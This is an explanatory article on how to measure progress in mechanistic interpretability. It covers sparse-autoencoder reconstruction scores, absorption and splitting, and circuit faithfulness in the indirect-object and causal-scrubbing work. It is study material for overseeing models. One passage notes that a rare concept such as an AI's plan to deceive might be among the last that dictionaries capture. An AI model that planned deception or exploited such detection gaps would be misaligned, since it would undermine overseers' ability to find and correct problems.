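# Quantitative targets for progress in interpretability research

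## What interpretability tries to explain and what a target needs

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Most of the argument about targets is in mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to work out what the model's internal numbers represent and how the model combines them into an answer.

Such a field is needed because of how people make these models. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually say why it did something, but a language model's behavior comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* repeats a remark by Chris Olah, his fellow co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that such systems are grown more than they are built. Anyone with the weights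 can read them all and record every number the model computes while producing an answer, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean.

### How a language model computes

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. It first splits the text into tokens and looks up each one in a table to get a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens.

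Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text. For instance, at the end of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", attention can bring in what earlier layers computed at the position of "Dallas". The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple function that sets negative values to zero or near zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons.

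Both parts add their result to the vector they received, so the vector at each position is a running total across the layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and almost every interpretability method uses activations.

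### Why single neurons are hard to read

Looking at neurons one at a time is the obvious approach, and it worked rather well for image models. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes neurons that detect cars, curves or floppy ears. He calls these detectors features, and he calls combinations of features and the weights between them circuits. According to Amodei, the car detector responds to active wheel detectors underneath it.

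Language models were harder to interpret. Amodei recalls that his team found some readable neurons early on, but the great majority responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature, in this wider sense, is a direction or unit inside a model that is meant to represent one concept, and it need not correspond to any one neuron.

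*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest possible case of superposition. Suppose a model has a single number in which to store two features, each either present or absent. It can record the first as +1 and the second as −1. A reader who takes positive values for the first feature and negative values for the second makes no mistake as long as at most one is present. When both are present, +1 and −1 cancel, and the result is the same as when neither is. If each feature independently appears in one input out of a hundred, both appear together in one out of ten thousand. The model can therefore store two features in one number with few errors, because the features are rare.

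Superposition is a bigger problem for a human reader. When thousands of features share the same space, their directions overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others. Shi and colleagues caution that a neuron responding to several features does not prove superposition. A model can also keep two features on perpendicular directions that lie at an angle to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both features even though they don't overlap. In both cases, individual neurons are the wrong units for reading the model's features.

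### Dictionaries, circuits and interventions

So researchers look for directions instead. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on many activations from one place in the model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary, each multiplied by a strength. Training balances two conflicting goals, keeping the sum close to the original activation and using few directions. A person or another language model then labels a direction based on the texts on which it is active. A transcoder applies the same idea to a step of computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input, which makes it easier to follow how one feature leads to another.

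Dictionary entries are candidate features, and their number is a poor measure of progress. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and he thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary for the same model with 34 million entries, of which about 12 million were live, meaning they still became active on some input. Researchers choose the dictionary's size before training, so a larger count doesn't necessarily mean they have found more of what the model contains.

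Researchers now use "circuit" to mean a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out one behavior. In Amodei's example, the question about Dallas activates a "Dallas" feature, which activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" produces "Austin". This is a causal claim, so researchers test it by intervening on the model. In an ablation, they replace a component's activity with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and see what changes. If the account of the Dallas question is right, replacing the "Texas" feature with "California" should change the answer to "Sacramento".

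Ablating a neuron, or switching it off, can show that a model hardly depends on it, even if the neuron responds very reliably to one kind of text. Shi and colleagues report an experiment on neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

In steering, the researcher also intervenes on the model, this time to change its behavior, by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one. For example, Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

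A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, without changing the model, to detect a property they have chosen in advance, such as whether a text is in French. Probes take little compute, and a successful one shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it or even learned it. In one chess study that Shi and colleagues cite, probes on a model with random weights scored 0.89 out of 1 at detecting whether a player could still castle, because castling rights correlate with how many moves have been played.

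### What turns a measure into a target

All of these tools produce measurements. A measurement becomes a target when someone adds enough detail that two people with opposite opinions about interpretability would have to agree on whether researchers had hit it. This requires six things, and "Explain 90% of variance", a possible goal for a sparse autoencoder, has two of them.

| Part | What it settles | "Explain 90% of variance" |
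|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What researchers measure | Present: the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reproduces |
| Threshold | How much is enough | Present, without a reason for choosing 90 over 70 or 99 |
| Date | By when | Missing |
| Baseline | What a simpler or trivial method already scores | Missing |
| Set of cases | Which models, layers and texts, and under what constraints | Missing |
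| Judge | Who decides whether the result counts | Missing |

The 90% target constrains almost nothing unless it specifies a model, a layer and a limit on active features. A dictionary that may use more directions at once reconstructs activations better, so a researcher can raise the percentage by giving up the sparsity that made the dictionary readable. Leaving out the baseline is nearly as serious a problem. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique much older than language models, will also reproduce 90% of the variance if one keeps enough components, and few people would call the result an explanation of the model.

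Even when a computer calculates the score, someone has to judge what researchers can claim once they reach the threshold. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) it looks back on that work with some regret. New designs lowered the error, but the team could not say how low it needed to go, or how to tell from a given error what the dictionaries were good for.

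Robert Wiblin, summarizing his July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, suggests that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should be enough to get by if other safety techniques fill the gaps. Nobody can calculate that percentage without a complete list of the concepts the model was using, so as a target it fails at the first row of the table, though it seems reasonable as a rough ambition.

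### The missing answer key

Nobody has a correct explanation of any large model to compare a proposed one with, and training doesn't produce one. This is the main reason interpretability lacks the standard ways of scoring results that other parts of machine learning have. Researchers can, for example, compare an image classifier's guess with a label that a person wrote, or run a coding model's program to see whether it passes its tests.

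Researchers can check an explanation's consequences, and different checks support claims of very different strength. Shi and colleagues sort these claims into six levels. The weakest is that information about a feature is present somewhere in the activations. Stronger claims are that a method has recovered the feature's actual direction, and that the model still behaves normally when reconstructions replace its activations. The strongest is that an account predicts how the model will respond to changes that were not used to build the account. Evidence for a claim at one level does not necessarily support a claim at another, and a good deal of confusion about progress comes from citing a result at one level as if it established a claim at a higher one.

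The other way around the problem is to work where the answer is known, and accept a loss of realism. The purest version uses artificial data. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers made up 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, mixed them into artificial activations, and trained dictionaries of exactly 3,200 entries on the result. Two widely used designs reproduced about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. Another design recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting. A dictionary can therefore get a respectable reconstruction score and still be almost completely wrong, and on a real model nobody could tell from the score alone whether it was.

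Board games are a more realistic test. A model trained on transcripts of chess games can predict moves better by tracking the board, and the rules determine the board's state after every move. On a measure of how well single dictionary entries identified properties of the board, the best dictionaries scored 0.48. Linear probes scored 0.98 on the same model, and dictionaries trained on a model with random weights scored 0.11. These baselines show that the dictionaries found real information about the board but missed much of what the probes detected. However, the researchers chose which board properties to test, and the model may rely on others they didn't think of.

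Researchers can also study smaller models. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform small algorithmic tasks. ARC offers them as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. Most proposals lack a fixed set of cases like this, but *AlgZoo* doesn't come with explanations of how its models work, and ARC describes them as uninterpreted.

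Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks the field can tolerate some vagueness about its final goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he concedes that full understanding has no watertight definition, but notes that AI capabilities research advanced very fast without a good definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) either. The comparison is fair for the final goal, but capabilities researchers could measure their progress with thousands of exam questions and programming problems whose answers anyone could check. Interpretability researchers have had to invent substitutes for these.

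Interpretability researchers have proposed several ways to measure progress. Builders of sparse dictionaries have mostly tracked reconstruction error and counted a decrease as progress. Researchers who trace circuits measure how much of a model's behavior their circuits account for. Gao wants full understanding and would measure progress toward it with tests so strict that current methods are far from passing them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes useful tasks, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior. Other teams deliberately plant a problem in a model and test whether investigators can find it. David Bau of Northeastern University, who replied to the DeepMind team in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), represents researchers who would rather be guided by curiosity than by metrics. This dispute among specialists became pressing when Amodei,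 who thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, announced Anthropic's goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

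## Progress as lower reconstruction error

Researchers who build sparse dictionaries consider one dictionary a better account of a model than another if it reproduces more of the model's activations and uses fewer features at a time. Close reproduction means the dictionary leaves little out, and a short list of active features gives a person some chance of understanding it.

### The training loss and the frontier

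Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from the standard design. They worked at OpenAI, and the first author is the same Leo Gao who later argued for full understanding. The autoencoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, one for each dictionary entry, and then turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

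Each row of the matrix W measures how strongly one feature is present. ReLU sets negative results to zero, which leaves most features inactive. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and the offsets b and c are further numbers for training to adjust. Training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives fewer active features and more error.

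Researchers want a small number of active features and use the sum of strengths as a convenient proxy. Penalizing this sum also makes the autoencoder underestimate every strength, because lower strengths reduce the penalty. Gao and colleagues therefore dropped the second term and kept only the k largest strengths, a design called TopK. For *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues trained dictionaries on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models with another design, JumpReLU. In this design, each feature counts as inactive below its own threshold, and the loss directly penalizes the number of active features.

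Researchers usually state the error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If those averages are 10 and 50, the dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and explains 80%. A dictionary that always output the mean activation would explain 0%. The other score, L0, is the average number of features active per token.

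Plotting error against L0 for many dictionaries gives a curve called the error-sparsity frontier. A new design counts as progress if its curve lies below the old design's, meaning it makes smaller errors with the same number of active features. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, claims this improvement on two small open models, at three dictionary sizes and four levels of sparsity.

Single points are much less informative than curves. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) trained eight designs at their default settings, which gave L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808, so it had to pick versions with L0 close to a shared target of 219 before comparing them. *ClasSAE* (2026) compares designs at a target of about 380 active features. The standard design explained 89.9% of the variance, with a slightly lower L0 than its rivals, and JumpReLU explained 98.6%. One design that sets its own sparsity reached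 99.1%, but it used 1,184 features per token, and *ClasSAE* rightly excludes it from the comparison.

### Loss recovered and the compute it hides

A dictionary can reproduce most of the variance and still drop the part that the model needs for its next prediction. Researchers check for this by running the model with reconstructions in place of the activations at one layer. They then measure how much worse it predicts text, using cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered puts the result on a scale between a model with that layer's activations set to zero and the intact model:

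loss recovered = (zeroed loss − loss with reconstructions) / (zeroed loss − original loss)

A hypothetical model has a loss of 2.0. Zeroing a layer's activations raises the loss to 10.0, and replacing them with reconstructions raises it to 2.4. The loss recovered is (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 95%.

The 95% score is high mostly because the baseline is so bad. At a loss of 10.0, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which is not far from guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, so almost anything does better. The remaining gap of 0.4 lowers the typical probability of the right token from about 13.5% to 9%. A much smaller model might predict text just as well as that and would also score 95%, but that wouldn't mean it accounted for 95% of what the larger model can do.

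The score also changes with the baseline. If replacing the layer's activations with their average, instead of zero, gives a loss of 4.0, the same dictionary recovers 80%. Shi and colleagues find both baselines in the literature and warn against comparing scores that use different ones.

Gao and colleagues proposed training compute as a more natural unit. A language model's loss falls fairly predictably as developers spend more compute on training it, so each loss corresponds to an amount of compute. They trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on activations from one layer of GPT-4. By the usual measure, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, a summary for a general audience, lists this among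 the work's limitations and adds that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

This is now a historical result about a model from 2023. It has not replaced the older ratio, and both *Aligned Training* and *From States to Dynamics* still measure loss recovered from a zeroed layer. One likely reason is that the conversion requires losses for a family of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which OpenAI had for GPT-4 but outsiders often lack.

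### Scoring whether features make sense

Researchers use automated interpretability scoring to measure whether features can be understood, which error and sparsity do not show. A language model writes a description of a feature based on texts where the feature is strongly active. It then uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's score.

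The scoring details vary a good deal. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to score 1,000 randomly chosen features per dictionary. They tested each feature on 70 texts that activated it, spread evenly from its weakest to its strongest activity, and 50 that did not. *Tree SAE* (2026) scores 200 features and has the model predict how examples rank by activity.

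A description can score well even when it is wrong. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An early version of the scoring gave a high score to a description covering every use of "stop". That description includes all the cases where the feature is active (high recall) but also many where it isn't (low precision). The problem gets worse as larger dictionaries produce more specific features.

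Gao and colleagues tried a method that uses less compute and describes features as short patterns of tokens with wildcards, and measured the descriptions' precision and recall. Dictionaries with more entries and fewer active features were generally the easiest to describe. Allowing more active features made descriptions worse but, up to a point, made it easier to find features matching known concepts such as sentiment. The best point on the frontier therefore differs even between quality measures.

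The automated scores are also noisy. Shi and colleagues cite an audit by Chanin in which differences between dictionaries were only 1.8 times as large as the noise, too small to choose reliably between them using a single version of each. In another study they cite, dictionaries with random, untrained directions scored 0.87, while trained ones scored 0.90.

### The case for lowering the error

Reconstruction error has practical advantages that most rival measures lack. It is easy to calculate because it requires only activations. It needs no labels, so nobody has to decide in advance which concepts a model ought to have. Two teams can compare their dictionaries directly if they use the same model, layer and number of active features. Reconstruction scores were also the best measure for distinguishing between designs in Chanin's audit.

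The argument for low reconstruction error is stronger if the goal is a complete account of a model. If a dictionary omits part of an activation, an explanation built from its features omits that part too, unless researchers include it as an unexplained "error node". A complete explanation therefore requires low error, though low error doesn't guarantee that an explanation is good.

Gao and colleagues also found that reconstruction error, which is easy to compute, improved along with measures that are harder to compute. When they held the number of active features fixed and enlarged the dictionary, reconstruction error and the damage to the model's predictions fell together along a smooth curve. Larger dictionaries also generally did better on the other quality measures.

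Some of the best recent support for this measure comes from a method without a sparse dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. After initial training on summaries, the pair typically explained 30–40% of the variance. Training both models to reduce reconstruction error then raised this to 60–80%. The descriptions also became more informative during this stage, for instance about a user's occupation, although nobody had labeled the activations with the right answers.

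The error score does not require readable text, so the team kept the descriptions readable with the practice stage and a penalty on drifting too far from it. The finished descriptions usually get the general theme right but still contain false details, such as a particular king whom the text never mentions. Training for low error seems useful, even if it can't guarantee accurate descriptions. The method also works outside Anthropic. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a separate training run on Qwen, an open model, that explained 70% of the variance with a fifth of the data, compared with 75% in Anthropic's version.

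### How low is low enough?

The DeepMind team complained that it could not tell how low the error needed to go, and the frontier itself does not show this. Gao and colleagues point out that the frontier's best possible endpoint is useless. A dictionary with unlimited entries, one at every activation the model could produce, would reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active feature per token, but it would be a lookup table with no structure to learn from.

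High scores are also easy to get on narrow data. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports explained variance above 99.6% for dictionaries trained on 2,000 task examples per language, or about 300,000 to 420,000 tokens. The dictionary for one model had 114,688 entries, about one for every three or four training tokens. The score shows a close fit to those tasks, but it is not a reliable measure of how well the dictionaries describe the model in general. For one small model, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports about the same explained variance before training as after.

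A more basic problem is that squared error weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, and the model may hardly use the directions that vary most. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary by Braun and colleagues that had 593 features in a cluster around one high-variance direction. Except at the first token, changing the activation along that direction barely affected the model's output. A dictionary that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations had two features there.

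The opposite can happen too. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a model's internal vector for a concept into two parts. The smaller part, built from directions that affect which words the model is likely to produce, held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The researchers asked the model to name members of a category. Swapping the smaller part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. It also doesn't show that dictionaries tend to miss the smaller part. But if the result holds up, a dictionary could explain more than 90% of the variance and still leave out most of what decides the answer.

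Larger dictionaries find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error. Leask and colleagues took features from a large dictionary that resembled nothing in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one, which reduced its squared error by about 10%. According to Engels and colleagues, earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet found that dictionaries learn concepts in a predictable order that depends on how often the concepts occur. This is a problem for safety if the concepts that matter most are rare, as a plan to deceive might be, because they would be among the last that dictionaries learn.

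### Splitting and absorption

Many new entries in a larger dictionary are narrower versions of an old concept rather than new concepts, which is called feature splitting. For example, one feature for apostrophes might become several, each for apostrophes in a different context. The model may sometimes make the same distinctions, but the training loss can favor splitting even when the model doesn't make them.

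Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration of this by Makelov and colleagues, who made artificial activations from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. The right dictionary has two entries, one per cluster. But a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed entries got a lower training loss than the best possible two-entry dictionary across a wide range of values of λ. This result holds even with unlimited data.

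Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model has perpendicular features for words that start with S and for the word "short", and both are present with strength 1 on "short". An accurate dictionary uses an entry for each, so the strengths sum to 2. In a different dictionary, the "short" entry points in the combined direction of both features, and the S entry is inactive on "short". The reconstruction is the same, but only one entry is active, and the sum of strengths falls to 1, or to about 1.4 if every entry must have length 1, as is common. Training therefore favors the second dictionary, and a person who interprets its S entry as "starts with S" will be wrong about "short".

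Chanin and colleagues developed this argument and found an example in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. One feature detected words beginning with S quite well but did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters as the first letter, and no other feature had even a tenth of that effect. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35%, and they rose as dictionaries got larger and sparser. These rates come from one spelling task and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand, so they may not carry over to other concepts. Still, judging dictionaries by the frontier encourages people to build larger and sparser ones.

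Dictionaries with too few entries have the opposite problem. Training merges features that often occur together into one, because this lowers the error. Researchers call this hedging.

One remedy for absorption, called Matryoshka training, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations alone, then progressively larger parts, up to the whole. The early part tends to represent general concepts, which are then less likely to be absorbed into specific ones. This training can reduce reconstruction accuracy. In *ClasSAE*, a Matryoshka dictionary explained 96.8% of the variance, against 97.3% for an ordinary dictionary that selects features in a similar way. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites reduced absorption as a reason for using a version of Matryoshka training across the release. Experienced builders therefore already accept slightly more error in exchange for features they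 trust more, which is hard to reconcile with treating error as the measure of progress.

### What the remaining error contains

Reconstruction error would not need explaining if it were unstructured noise, and Gao and colleagues found signs that some of it might be. Error fell steadily as dictionaries grew, but their curves fitted much better when they added a constant, which represents a level of error that larger dictionaries would approach but never go below. Unstructured noise in the activations was one possible cause, since dictionaries trained on pure noise barely improve with size.

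Much of the error is systematic, as Engels and colleagues showed using open dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They ran about 247,000 activations through the dictionaries and fitted a linear map that predicts each error from the original activation. On held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. Predicting only the size of the error worked better, at 70% to 95%. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same passages as smaller ones.

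They call the part that the map predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same for a given number of active features. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features, they fitted this curve:

fraction unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of entries)^(−0.317)

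The curve gives about 31% unexplained for 16,000 entries and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation to dictionaries nobody had trained, and a different method might leave less unexplained. But if the curve is right, most of the possible improvement from enlarging dictionaries of this kind on that layer has been achieved by a million entries.

The nonlinear part also behaved differently in other tests. When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on each part, the dictionary for nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. A better procedure for choosing feature strengths reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. These differences are modest, but they are consistent with the idea that nonlinear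 error contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would capture. Nonlinear error still matters, because each part worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. On clinical text, the specialized dictionaries left less error, and a linear map could predict a smaller share of that error. This suggests that part of the linear error consists of features that a general dictionary was too small to include. Researchers can recover those features by adding entries or training on a narrower subject, but the nonlinear error may need a different kind of method.

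### Recent figures

In 2024, Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance at a middle layer. Most figures from 2026 are higher. The 2026 figures include those in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, which gives results for eight training runs on each of two layers.

| Work | What it reconstructs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
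| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude activations, from descriptions in words | 60–80% |
| *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* | Nearly all the model components it analyzes | 80–90% |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | Layers 3 and 4 of one model | About 89% and 84–85% |
| *ClasSAE* | Activations, with a target of about 380 active features | 90–99%, depending on design |
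| *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* | Activations on a narrow set of tasks | Above 99.6% |

Comparisons within a single study are better evidence of progress than the rise from 65% to 99% over two years, because the studies behind that rise differ in their models, layers, texts and numbers of active features. In *ClasSAE*, switching from the standard design to JumpReLU cut unexplained variance from about 10% to 1.4% with a similar number of active features. That is a large gain in fitting activations, but without the loss expressed in terms of compute, it is hard to tell how much of the model's ability depends on the remaining 1.4%.

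## Progress as a larger share of behavior explained by circuits

For researchers who trace circuits, interpretability advances when named circuits account for a larger share of what a model does. They pick one behavior, name the components they think produce it, ablate everything else, and check how much of the behavior remains. The aim is to explain how the model gets from a question to an answer, which a dictionary can leave unexplained even when it reproduces nearly all of an activation.

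### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers need a score for a behavior before they can measure the share a circuit explains, and most use the logit difference. A logit is the number a model gives each token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "Mary" is 3.5 higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John".

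Faithfulness puts a circuit's score on a scale between a fully ablated model and an intact one:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full-model score − fully ablated score)

Researchers measure the circuit score by running the model with every component outside the circuit ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0%, and one that matches the full model scores 100%. Scores can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so a higher score isn't always better.

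The full model always scores 100% on faithfulness, so a researcher could get a perfect score by including every component in the circuit. Minimality rules this out by requiring every component in the circuit to affect the behavior. Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the behavior, including backup components that do the same job. To test completeness, researchers ablate the same components in the circuit and in the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still behave similarly.

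### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed these criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild*, along with what became the field's standard example. They studied GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

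GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and each moves its own information between positions in the text. The team worked backward from the output. They replaced one head's direct contribution to the answer with its contribution on a sentence about three unrelated people, and checked whether the logit difference changed. They then looked for the heads that influenced the important ones, and so on.

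The team found 26 heads that seemed to carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Others move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the "name mover" heads attend less to "John", so that they copy "Mary" into the output. A few heads make the right answer less likely, and the team guessed that this reduces the model's loss when it is wrong.

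To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues set every other head to its average activation on the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score. (They divided by the full score without subtracting a fully ablated one.)

That 87% covers less of the model's behavior than it seems to. The team left all the MLPs intact, and the model could not do the task when they switched off every MLP after the first layer. The logit difference also compares only two names and ignores every other word the model might produce. The model gave the right name an average probability of just 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small completes such sentences correctly 79.7% of the time.

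The circuit did worse on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the team sampled. The circuit and the model stayed close when the team removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But the team also searched for the most damaging subsets and found some that left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference. On minimality, removing any one head could change the score by at least 1%, given some choice of other heads to remove with it.

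"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a smaller circuit that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right answer. This circuit scored within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone. But it was the worse explanation, because it failed the easier completeness tests.

### What later tests found

Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a sentence that also repeats "Mary" should cause errors. On such sentences, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding an extra "John" instead did not have this effect. They acknowledged that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

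In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on sentences like these. If the circuit followed the published procedure, it should have failed.

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
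| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain because of the ablation used to test it. In the published circuit, only the second "John" has a path into the heads that detect duplicates, so the ablation removes the same information about "Mary". The circuit can then suppress only "John", which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, information about both names reaches those heads.

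Nainani and colleagues still reach a fairly favorable conclusion. When they searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% of the connections in common. But the three-step procedure, which is the part a person would call the explanation, did not hold up well.

### How the ablation changes the score

Mean ablation removes whatever varies between inputs and keeps whatever is constant. Resampling, which takes a component's activity from another input, keeps the values realistic but may bring in misleading information, such as a different name. An invented example shows how much the choice can matter for the same circuit in the same model:

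| | Mean ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Everything ablated | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Circuit | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Faithfulness | 2.5 / 3.0 = 83% | 1.8 / 3.4 = 53% |

A headline saying that researchers had explained 83% of the behavior would be as accurate as one saying 53%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this kind of sensitivity in real circuits. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same ablation method. They retested the indirect-object circuit under several methods. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads rather than connections between heads. Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. The version that best matched the original claim, with specific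 connections at specific word positions, had a median score well over 100%.

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then calculated a percentage. Reversing the order, by calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging, gives a substantially higher number. The scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the sentences, which is a problem when using it to explain a particular answer.

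Miller and colleagues don't think any one ablation is correct for every purpose. Setting heads to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a faithful circuit has to include the parts that compute it. Mean ablation over similar sentences supplies that information, so the circuit doesn't need those parts. The ablation therefore partly defines the task, and a target such as "90% faithful" is incomplete unless it specifies which ablation is used.

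### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary ablation test checks which components matter, but not whether a researcher is right about what each one computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test of both. Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to decide whether the first or the second is greater than 3.

1. The researcher states a hypothesis and matches each part of it to a part of the model. Here, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant.
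2. The researcher picks an input, say 5, 6, 7, and replaces the activity of C with its activity on a randomly chosen input. If C is irrelevant, nothing should change.
3. For A, the researcher uses an input on which A should give the same result. The first number in 8, 0, 4 is also greater than 3, so A's activity on that input should work equally well. The algorithm makes such swaps for every part, from the output back to the input, often using a different replacement input for each.
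4. The researcher repeats this for many inputs and measures how much performance remains.

The Redwood team applied the method to a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced. On their scale, the intact model scores 100%, and shuffling the correct labels gives 0%. They started from a claim about what information three heads pass to the output. Adding an account of how two of those heads work gave a score of 88%, and adding an account of the third instead gave 84%. Adding both accounts lowered the score to 72%.

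This drop is typical, because a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps and so has more chances to be wrong. A vague hypothesis can get a high score because it claims very little. Percentages are therefore hard to compare without also comparing how detailed each hypothesis is. The 87% for the indirect-object circuit, for example, comes from testing only a list of heads.

The team also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. In a two-layer model, the simple version of this account recovered 35% of performance. The team raised this to 86% by adding more information paths to the account and letting the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one.

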